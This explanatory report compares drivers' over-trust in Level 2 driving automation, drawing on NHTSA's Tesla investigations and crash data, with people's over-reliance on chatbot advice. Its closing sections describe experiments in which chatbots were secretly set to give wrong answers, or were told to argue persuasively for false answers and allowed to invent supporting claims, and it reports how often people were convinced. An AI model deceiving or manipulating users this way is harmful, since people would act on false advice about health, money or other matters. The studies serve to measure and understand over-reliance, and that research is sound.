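# What partial driving automation teaches about over-trust in AI assistants

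## Partial automation, chatbot advice and the meaning of over-trust

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road constantly and remains responsible for the driving. Tesla's Autopilot, on the road since the mid-2010s, is the best-known example. Drivers have to supervise a system that rarely needs their help, and ten years of crash investigations and driver studies have documented how often they stop supervising it.

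Chatbots, which are general AI assistants built on language models, put people who ask them for advice in a position that looks similar. A chatbot usually answers well but sometimes answers wrongly in the same tone, and its maker leaves the user to tell the difference. Since 2023, several writers have argued that the problems with partly automated cars foreshadow problems with chatbots. Whether they do depends on what the driver and the chatbot user each have to notice, and on whether they could notice it.

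### What Level 2 means

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016, which dates from 2014. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a US public-education group, describes what the car does and what the person in the driver's seat must do at each level. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help, such as automatic emergency braking. A Level 1 car steers or controls its speed. A Level 2 car does both at once, typically by combining lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which matches the speed of the car ahead. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions, such as a traffic jam, and the person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car, such as a local driverless taxi, never needs the person to take over, and a Level 5 car would drive anywhere in any conditions.

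Responsibility for driving shifts from the person to the system between Levels 2 and 3. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the complete driving task, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an edition of J3016. At Level 2 it performs only part of that task, and the person is still driving even with both feet off the pedals. SAE International's *SAE Update* (2022) gives the typical setting as free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather. The roads, speeds and conditions a system is designed for are its operational design domain. Inside that domain the car keeps its lane and its distance, and the driver does everything else, which includes noticing a stopped fire engine or a faded lane marking, judging whether the car is responding, and steering or braking if it is not. A Level 3 car has to alert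 the driver when it needs help, but a Level 2 car can fail without any signal, so its driver has to spot the need unprompted.

Products with very different abilities count as Level 2. Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026) describes Autopilot as a package of cruise control that follows the car in front and Autosteer, which keeps the car centred in its lane. In January 2026 Tesla stopped including the package on new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America, so buyers there who want lane-keeping now subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for $99 a month. That system also makes turns and handles city streets, but the driver's duties are the same. Tesla's page for buyers, *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, asks for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel and states that neither system makes the car autonomous.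 Tesla has begun to call Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports, but keeps the old name in the United States. Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera tracks the driver's face. They are still Level 2 because drivers must keep their eyes on the road.

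### Trust, reliance and their failures

In ordinary speech, "over-trust" refers to both a feeling and an act. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) separates the two. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system does or recommends. Beliefs about a system influence trust, trust influences the intention to rely on it, and circumstances determine whether people act on that intention. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people also sometimes rely on a system they do not much trust because they have to. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a weak measure of what people will do.

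Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They call it overtrust when it exceeds the system's abilities and distrust when it falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted its automated navigation and failed to step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust led operators in some paper mills to reject automated controllers and lose the benefit of them.

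The standard vocabulary for the behaviour comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished use, misuse and disuse of automation. Use is voluntarily switching a system on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can appear as a failure to monitor or a biased decision. Disuse is neglect of a system that would have helped, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. They add a fourth term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people who work with it. A person can misuse automation in this sense without breaking any rule. Safety regulators, by contrast, use "foreseeable misuse" to mean use that goes against the instructions but that the maker could have predicted and designed against.

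*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition of over-reliance, in which a person either adopts a wrong output or delegates to a system when delegation is undesirable. The second form can occur even when the machine makes no error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email that Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, wrote in 2016 after trying Autopilot in a Model X. McNeill had become so comfortable that he kept missing motorway exits while "immersed in emails or calls". The car had done nothing wrong, but it was running without a supervisor, which a count of crashes would not show.

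Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects or ignores a system that is right. Attempts to reduce one can increase the other, so a fair test has to measure both.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong. The user accepts 88 of the 100, split as follows.

| | Right advice (80) | Wrong advice (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 76 | 12 |
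| Rejected | 4 | 8 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that the user accepted, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that the user rejected, here 4 of 80, or 5%.

The total of 88 acceptances is not enough to work out either rate. Someone who accepted all 80 right answers and 8 wrong ones would also have accepted 88, with an over-reliance rate of 40% and no under-reliance. So would someone who accepted 68 right answers and all 20 wrong ones, with an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of 15%.

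Suppose a warning makes the first user more suspicious of every answer, so that they accept only 60 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Over-reliance falls from 60% to 40%, but under-reliance rises from 5% to 25%. The user now rejects four more wrong answers and sixteen more right ones. That may be worthwhile if the wrong answers concern drug doses, but not if they concern recipes.

A person who accepts wrong advice may have already believed the same thing, in which case the advice changed nothing. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 account for this by having people answer, see the advice and then revise if they wish. Suppose the user in the table had done so. On the 20 questions where the chatbot was wrong, the user's first answer was right 10 times and they abandoned it 4 times, so the advice spoiled 40% of the answers it could have spoiled. In the other 10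 cases, their first answer was wrong, and they accepted the chatbot's wrong advice in 8. On the 80 questions where the chatbot was right, the user was wrong at first on 30 and switched to the right answer on 26 of those.

By this count the user started with 60 right answers and finished with 82, slightly more than the chatbot's own 80. A user can therefore over-rely at a high rate and still make better decisions overall. Researchers also count over-reliance differently, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), for example, includes cases in which a person swaps one wrong answer for another, which the calculation above leaves out.

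### Two supervision tasks side by side

The example treats advice as a series of separate choices, each with a right answer. Driving with a Level 2 system is continuous, and the two tasks differ in most other ways too.

| | Driver with a Level 2 system | Person asking a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Time to react | Seconds, sometimes less than one | Usually minutes or days |
| Visibility of the error | Mostly in plain view through the windscreen | Often hidden in a fluent answer |
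| Ability to do the task alone | Nearly every licensed driver has it | Varies; many people ask because they lack it |
| Feedback afterwards | Immediate | Late, unclear or absent |
| Who is harmed | Driver, passengers, other road users | Mostly the user; also the user's clients, patients or readers |
| What a sensor could observe | Steering force, head position, gaze | Clicks, reading time, edits, follow-up questions |

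A driver needs no expertise to recognise a stopped truck or to know that they should brake. The difficulty is watching the road and understanding the scene in time. But someone who asks a chatbot whether a symptom needs a doctor may read a wrong answer three times with full attention and still miss the error, because spotting it takes the medical knowledge they were asking for.

A chatbot user usually has time to check an answer on a medical site or with a pharmacist, while a driver heading for a barrier has no comparable chance. But the user often sees no reason to check. A driver whose car drifts across a line learns within a second to trust it less, whereas poor advice about a pension may take twenty years to come to light, and by then nobody connects it with the conversation.

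Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's output can be partly right or a matter of opinion, and that people also consult chatbots about life choices and ethical questions that have no agreed answer. The two error rates in the worked example require a known correct answer, so they cover only part of what people ask.

### Who has drawn the comparison

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that the software in cars and the software in chatbots work on the same principles. Both use statistics to guess what comes next, whether a word or a steering input, and neither understands the situation. This makes their failures hard to predict. Cars brake hard for no obvious reason, for example, and a language model may reply differently when the user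 changes only the order of the words.

This argument is about machines, and the language models of 2023 are a poor guide to how reliable their successors are. It still matters for supervision, because a person who cannot tell where a system will fail has to check everything or take a chance. Cummings also concedes that the stakes differ, since a car can kill while a language model merely produces nonsense, but the difference is smaller when people ask a model about symptoms and doses.

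*The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars*, a 2024 Irish Times column by Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times, shifts the focus from the machine to the person using it. It is about complacency, the tendency to check an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, tells O'Connor that automation's effect on attention is "like giving people a sedative". O'Connor expects the same effect in other fields that are adopting automated "co-pilots", from coding to medicine, but this is an inference, since her evidence comes from cars, aviation and manufacturing.

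Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), discuss Tesla alongside airliners and two US missile defence systems as cases of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system even against contrary evidence. They cite NHTSA's conclusion that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged, but the lesson they draw from the Tesla case is that the risk grows with the gap between what users believe a system can do and what it can actually do. They recommend qualification standards for users. They offer this as a lesson for AI in general and do not test it on chatbots.

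*My Self-Driving Car Crash* (Krikorian, 2026), an essay in The Atlantic, gives the most personal account of this comparison. Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving-car division, was riding with his children in his Tesla in Full Self-Driving mode on a residential street in the San Francisco Bay Area when the steering wheel jerked during a turn. His hands were on the wheel and he tried to take over, but the car hit a wall. He had first used the system only on highways, then tried it on a local road, where it worked well enough that using it became a habit. He describes the same thing happening with chatbots, where users read every answer carefully in the first week and are copying and pasting by the third. He also notes that when either system fails, the maker can point to the terms of service and the user takes the blame.

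Krikorian says he does not know what the software did in the seconds before the crash, so the case cannot show that it was at fault. His description of a three-week slide into complacency with chatbots is based on experience, not measurements. His account is still hard to dismiss, because his team had trained drivers to intervene when a self-driving car made a mistake, and he grew complacent anyway.

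### The main reason for doubt

The best objection to comparing cars with chatbots rests on a distinction that Kahn and colleagues make. They separate errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which a person follows an incorrect direction. They classify drivers' errors with partial automation as errors of omission. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers often describe over-reliance as an error of commission, and following bad advice from a chatbot fits that description. If that is right, the typical driver fails to pay attention, while the typical chatbot user reads the bad advice and is convinced by it. A camera that detects when a driver looks away addresses inattention but would not help a chatbot user judge advice. A decade of lessons about drivers' attention might therefore be of little use to people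 whose problem is judgement.

There is also evidence that people do not always over-trust AI advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on 24 matches of a trivia game in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates. On one type of question, the human players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, as players missed 3.9% of the chances to gain from correct suggestions and over-relied on misleading ones in 1.7% of cases.

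These players were unusual advisees because they knew the subject, had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and had watched the systems blunder in public. A person with a worrying symptom has none of those protections. The other half of the experiment looks more like driving. On a second type of question, the AI teammates could answer on their own, at the risk of a penalty for the whole team, and the humans could only decide when to mute them. Experts who were good at weighing advice were slow to mute a system that acted by itself. They did so later than the ideal moment in 73% of cases, although in the 18% of cases in which they muted too early, they were off by a wide margin.

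The objection also makes driving sound simpler than it is, because drivers using automation can make errors of judgement as well as of attention. O'Connor's column describes a test-track study of Volvo employees by Mikael Ljung Aust, a driver-behaviour specialist at the company. Distraction alerts kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the steering wheel, but almost 30% of them still let the car run straight into an object. In interviews afterwards, they said they had seen it coming and had trusted the car to deal with it until it was too late. Volvo employees may trust a Volvo more than other drivers would, so the figure may not generalise. But these drivers were paying attention, and their mistake was one of judgement, much like that of a reader who sees a doubtful answer from a chatbot and assumes it must be right.

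### Three ways a safeguard can succeed

The Volvo drivers complied with the alerts, but many still crashed. So a claim that a safeguard "works" could mean one of three things.

The weakest outcome is compliance, where people obey the safeguard. They put a hand back on the wheel when the car chimes, or click to confirm that they have read a chatbot's warning. Next comes supervision, where people watch or check more. A driver looks at the road and judges whether the car is responding to it. A chatbot user opens the cited source, or works out an answer independently and compares the two. The outcome that ultimately matters is reduced harm, meaning fewer crashes or fewer bad decisions based on wrong advice.

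Compliance is the easiest of the three to record because the product can log it. Supervision is harder to record. A camera can show where drivers are looking, and on Volvo's track they were looking at the object. With a chatbot, the most useful checking may happen on another website or in a conversation with a friend, where the product can't log it. On the road, harm is the hardest to measure because crashes are rare, and a study needs an enormous number of miles to detect a change in them. Chatbot experiments can come closer to measuring harm by planting wrong answers among right ones and counting how many people act on the wrong ones, provided they also count the right answers people reject.

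## Crash investigations and the finding of foreseeable misuse

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas using it hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road. It widened the inquiry in June 2022 under the reference EA22-002 and closed it in April 2024. By then it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on, and had concluded that both the system's design and its drivers were at fault.

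### How NHTSA sorted the crashes

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes two batches of crashes. For 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022, investigators studied camera footage, event recorders and data logs in depth. For another 510, up to August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's own narratives and had video and logs for only some. The two batches together break down as follows.

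| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
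| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its findings on 467 crashes and set the other 489 aside. The 467 were frontal crashes, crashes on slippery roads, and crashes after the system was accidentally switched off. All 14 deaths among them happened in frontal crashes.

For 109 of the frontal crashes in the earlier batch, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to a driver watching the road. It was visible for ten seconds or more in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in 8. An attentive driver would therefore have had at least five seconds to respond in 59 crashes (54%). A car at 70 mph covers about 156 metres in five seconds, and a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 110 metres to stop.

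Few drivers used the time they had to react. In 135 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. In July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

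These percentages describe only crashes. A driver who looked up and braked in time is not among the 135, so the 82% does not measure how often Autopilot users stop watching. NHTSA also gave no matching figure for frontal crashes without automation, in which some drivers brake late too. The evidence that these drivers failed to supervise is strong, but the evidence about why is weaker, because braking and steering logs do not record where a driver was looking. NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged, but some may have seen the object and waited for the car to deal with it, as the Volvo employees did on the test track.

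### Weak monitoring of a permissive system

The drivers were not supervising their cars when they crashed, even though they had met Tesla's criteria for an engaged driver. At the time, those criteria were based mainly on the force drivers applied to the steering wheel.

In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the case, NHTSA blamed a mismatch between Autopilot's weak driver engagement system and its permissive operating capabilities. Autopilot was easy to switch on and took over a large share of the control. It also ran in conditions outside Tesla's own recommendations, such as the wet roads where some of the cars lost grip. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier.

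When a driver tried to adjust the car's position by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas the other systems that NHTSA tested allowed the adjustment and then resumed lane centring by themselves. Tesla drivers therefore couldn't share the steering without losing the automatic steering, which gave them a reason to leave the wheel alone. NHTSA also thought that the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the system too much.

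Lax driver monitoring and a car that rarely needs correcting are worse together than either is alone. Drivers who must correct the car every few minutes have to keep watching even if monitoring is lax, but when the car can go for hours without correction, their attention depends more on the monitoring. In NHTSA's view, Tesla's design left a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do that "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

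### How part of the responsibility moved to the maker

A carmaker can cite driver misuse in its defence. Tesla tells drivers to stay attentive, and a driver who answers emails at 70 mph is ignoring that instruction. Tesla has often cited its disclaimers in lawsuits over serious accidents, according to a Reuters investigation carried by the trade publication Carrier Management (2026).

This defence is weaker when the misuse is foreseeable. If a maker can predict that many ordinary customers will ignore an instruction, the instruction is not an adequate safeguard, and the design has to allow for what people actually do. Tesla had plenty of warning by 2023. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot regulate carmakers, had examined a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, as early as 2016. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles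 Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) lists three later investigations, in Culver City, Delray Beach and Mountain View, in which drivers had again relied too much on the automation. After the Mountain View crash, the board urged NHTSA to examine the system for defects.

NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse played an apparent role, and it treated the pattern as a safety defect. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, conceding in its filing that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy had worked.

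The defect finding added a duty for the manufacturer to design the car so that fewer drivers would fail in a predictable way, but the police and the courts can still hold a Level 2 driver to account. The courts also decide who is liable for any particular death. The problem is not confined to Tesla, since the NTSB also found over-reliance in a fatal 2024 crash involving Ford's BlueCruise.

### Crash reports without a denominator

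The available crash counts could not have supported a simple comparison of crash rates, and NHTSA did not base its finding on one. Since July 2021 the agency has required makers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. A crash counts as serious if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, a vehicle needs towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is involved. By December 2025 Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total. Ford had filed 35, and nine makers had filed fewer than ten each.

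Much of this gap probably reflects how makers find out about crashes. Tesla's cars transmit crash data to the company, and 83% of its reports began that way. Ford's cars did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. The NTSB found that Ford learned of one fatal BlueCruise crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of another from the board's investigators about a month later. If two makers' cars drove the same distance and each fleet had 1,000 reportable crashes, but one maker heard of 900 and the other of 40, the database would show more than twenty times as many crashes for the first fleet, although the two were equally safe.

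NHTSA did not accept this as the whole explanation for Tesla's higher numbers. It pointed out that most of the other makers it questioned rely on customers' claims, and that Tesla misses crashes too. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags open in only 18% of police-reported crashes. A damaged antenna or poor signal can also keep crash data from reaching the company. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had not picked up.

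The agency relied instead on the details of individual crashes, such as how long the hazard was in view and what the driver did. Underreporting does not undermine that reasoning, because a crash with ten seconds' warning was avoidable however many others went unreported. But these details cannot show whether Autopilot made crashes more or less frequent. Calculating a crash rate requires the miles driven with the system on, which NHTSA's reporting order does not cover. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for some of the missing figures, including monthly mileage since July 2024 in each driving mode, manual driving among them (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

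### Tesla's safety figures and the objections

Tesla publishes its own crash rates, and its leaders have used them to make large safety claims. Its chief financial officer and board chair have called a car on Full Self-Driving ten times safer than one with a human driver, and Elon Musk has displayed a chart with a claimed 85% reduction in crashes. In a letter to NHTSA released in June (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal drew on the Reuters investigation to raise four objections.

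For its own cars, Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag opened, but for the national average it used crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed. Vehicles are often towed after milder crashes, so this makes human drivers look worse. Tesla names a federal sample of tow-away crashes among the sources it considered for its baseline. The senators also objected that Tesla compares its cars with all vehicles on US roads, which are much older on average and less likely to have modern safety features.

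Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a car swerves and the driver takes over eight seconds before it hits a barrier, Tesla's figure would leave that crash out. Some of the worst crashes may also be missing, because a car whose transmitter is destroyed sends no data.

All four problems would make Full Self-Driving look safer than it is. They undermine the claim that the system is ten times safer than a human driver, but they do not show that it is more dangerous than one, and the public data are not enough to settle that question. NHTSA told reporters that it was reviewing the letter, according to the Miami Herald. The tenfold claim also gives drivers who believe it little reason to watch the car.

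### Cars with and without Level 2

A fairer test compares similar cars with and without the system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published such a study in 2024, which the NTSB summarises. The study covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. It compared vehicles that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, and controlled for factors such as headlight ratings and visibility. The Level 2 vehicles did not have lower crash rates. The institute concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience.

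The newest of these vehicles dates from 2019, and the study included no Teslas, so it is weak evidence about current systems. It also tested the effect of having a Level 2 system, so a benefit or a harm could have gone unnoticed if owners seldom switched theirs on. The study still matters to the argument about misuse. Automatic emergency braking reduces crashes without needing supervision. If automated steering adds no further reduction, no safety gain offsets the risk that drivers stop watching.

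### Full Self-Driving and the sleeping drivers

In most of the frontal Autopilot crashes that NHTSA could time, the driver had several seconds to act. The agency's newer investigations concern Full Self-Driving, and in some of those cases even an attentive driver may have had little chance to step in.

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an inquiry in October 2025 into about 2.9 million cars. The agency had identified 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, in which 23 people were hurt. Cars had reportedly run red lights, in some cases after stopping completely, or had turned into oncoming lanes. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Some drivers complained that the system gave no warning of what it was about to do. NHTSA is examining whether such unexpected manoeuvres leave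 a driver enough time to supervise, and in December 2025 it requested data in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

In March 2026, NHTSA escalated a separate investigation, opened in October 2024, into crashes involving Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and airborne dust. The system relies on cameras alone, and the car should warn the driver when they cannot see properly. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system gave no warning or gave one only just before impact. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later software update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in how Tesla labels its data led to under-reporting. The case is now an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to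 recall FSD* explains that this stage typically precedes a recall.

NHTSA told Tesla in July that the drivers in these nine crashes may not have known they needed to intervene. A driver who sees fog still cannot tell whether the cameras are working properly in it. "Misuse" is a poor description of such a failure. The driver is in a similar position to a chatbot user who receives a wrong answer in the usual confident tone.

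Plain misuse also continues. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), a press release from the Illinois congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, describes his September 2026 letter to the US Transportation Secretary about 43 videos, collected by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. People had posted 17 of the videos that year. Krishnamoorthi wants makers to have adequate safeguards against "foreseeable misuse", a phrase from the letter quoted in *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026). Some owners get around the cabin camera with sunglasses, doll heads or photographs of themselves, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). One owner who sleeps while the car drives told NBC that the taboo had faded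 as the system improved.

The 43 videos cannot show how common sleeping at the wheel is, because nobody knows how many cases go unfilmed, but they make it hard for Tesla to call the behaviour unforeseeable. Tesla has also shown drivers the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", which invites people to use the system when they are least able to supervise it. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, had warned the company about this kind of prompt in a letter that cites Tesla's public statements of August 2025. She listed over-reliance among the foreseeable risks.

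In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes from federal filings (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). The public versions of such filings are heavily redacted. Markey and Blumenthal complain that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds the details as confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the driver had time to react.

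### Harm reports and liability for chatbots

When someone takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice, there is no equivalent of an airbag deployment to flag the harm, and the chatbot's maker may never hear of it. The AI Incident Database, a public register run by a non-profit, collects cases of harm from AI, mostly from news coverage, but companies are not required to report to it. A case of bad advice is included only if someone connects the harm with the chatbot and makes it public, which is roughly how Ford found out about its crash in San Antonio.

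Even a complete list of AI assistant cases would be harder to analyse than NHTSA's. An investigator would need the conversation and a record of what the user then did, and would have to judge whether an ordinary person could have spotted the error. NHTSA could measure how many seconds a truck had been in view, but there is no similar measure of how noticeable a mistake is in a paragraph about drug interactions.

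In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies included OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet. The orders were for a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. They focused more on young people's relationships with chatbots than on wrong answers.

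Lawsuits have come closer to addressing foreseeable misuse. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, a service offering chatbot characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide blame ChatGPT. In its November 2025 reply, OpenAI attributed the harm partly to the teenager's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the chatbot. This defence, which NHTSA's finding weakened for Tesla, depends on what the maker could have predicted.

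Both lawsuits concern suicide rather than a user's trust in a factual error. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small case decided by a British Columbia tribunal in 2024, does concern such trust. The airline's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the correct policy was on another page of its site. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another, and it ordered the airline to pay about C$800. But the chatbot was describing its own company's policy, so the reasoning may not extend to a general assistant that warns users to check its answers.

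The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to assess and reduce the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A general chatbot does not become high-risk under the Act merely because someone asks it about a symptom, so this duty would not cover much of the advice people now seek from chatbots.

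## How often people follow wrong advice from chatbots

No agency collects reports of bad chatbot advice the way NHTSA collects crash reports, so the best evidence on over-reliance comes from experiments in which researchers knew which answers were wrong. In these experiments, people accepted a chatbot's wrong answers between 21% and 96% of the time. Much of the variation depends on how sure people were of their own answers and whether they were told afterwards if the advice had been right.

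People who consult a chatbot may end up with a bad decision because they accept a wrong answer, reject a right one, or fail to get a right answer that the chatbot could have given. Only the first is over-reliance. A warning to be more sceptical would not help someone who asked the wrong question.

### Planted errors in reasoning puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people on short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one famous example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a chat window built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the rest, always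 with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people came to a university laboratory. About a third, chosen at random, had no chatbot. The others opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time.

The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because some of these people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. Comparing how many puzzles each group solved is a better guide. People without a chatbot solved 46%, while people with access to one solved 71% when it was set to give correct answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. Wrong advice therefore lowered the success rate by about 14 percentage points. Only about half of the participants opened the chat on any given puzzle, so the drop among those who did was about 27 points, assuming the wrong advice didn't affect the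 others.

The same figures show that people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people without one. Given how people used it, the chatbot would have helped on average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. But they were poor at noticing its errors. They were 12 points more confident in their answers than people without a chatbot, and their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the advice was wrong.

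In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people solve fewer puzzles but had little effect on how often they accepted wrong advice (72% with the limit, 75% without). In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They accepted wrong advice 58% of the time, compared with 80% for the others, and followed slightly more of the right advice. The experiment can't separate the effects of the rewards and the feedback, because the same participants received both.

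### Chatbots that argue for a wrong answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of feedback. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to make things up.

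In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table gives the share of participants who ended the fifth conversation agreeing with the adviser.

| Participant's own answer | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Adviser previously right 4 times out of 4 | Right 2 out of 4 | Right 0 out of 4 |
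|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

When participants were sure and correct, the adviser was always wrong in the fifth conversation. When they were unsure, it was wrong about half the time, and its wrong answers were as persuasive as its right ones. Unsure people often change their minds anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this at about 40% in the first experiment, compared with about 3% for people who were sure.

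Participants without feedback followed an adviser that had just given four wrong answers as readily as one that had given four right answers. The gap between the two rates, 48% and 38%, is small enough to be chance. Participants with feedback learned to discount the bad adviser, but the good one could then easily mislead them. Two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer they had been very sure of. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health or money are more like the participants without feedback.

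Knowledge gave participants some protection against wrong answers. The first two experiments opened with conversations about questions that participants felt sure of. In these, they came to accept 84% of the true answers they had disagreed with, but only 57% of the false ones. On questions they felt unsure of, they could not tell true answers from false ones.

Participants adopted an answer more often when the chatbot argued for it. In the last round of the third experiment, 42% of those who had a conversation adopted the chatbot's answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message stating it. The fourth experiment replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 and compared it with human advisers, who were other participants with no special expertise. When arguing for a false answer in the last round, GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time and the humans 33%.

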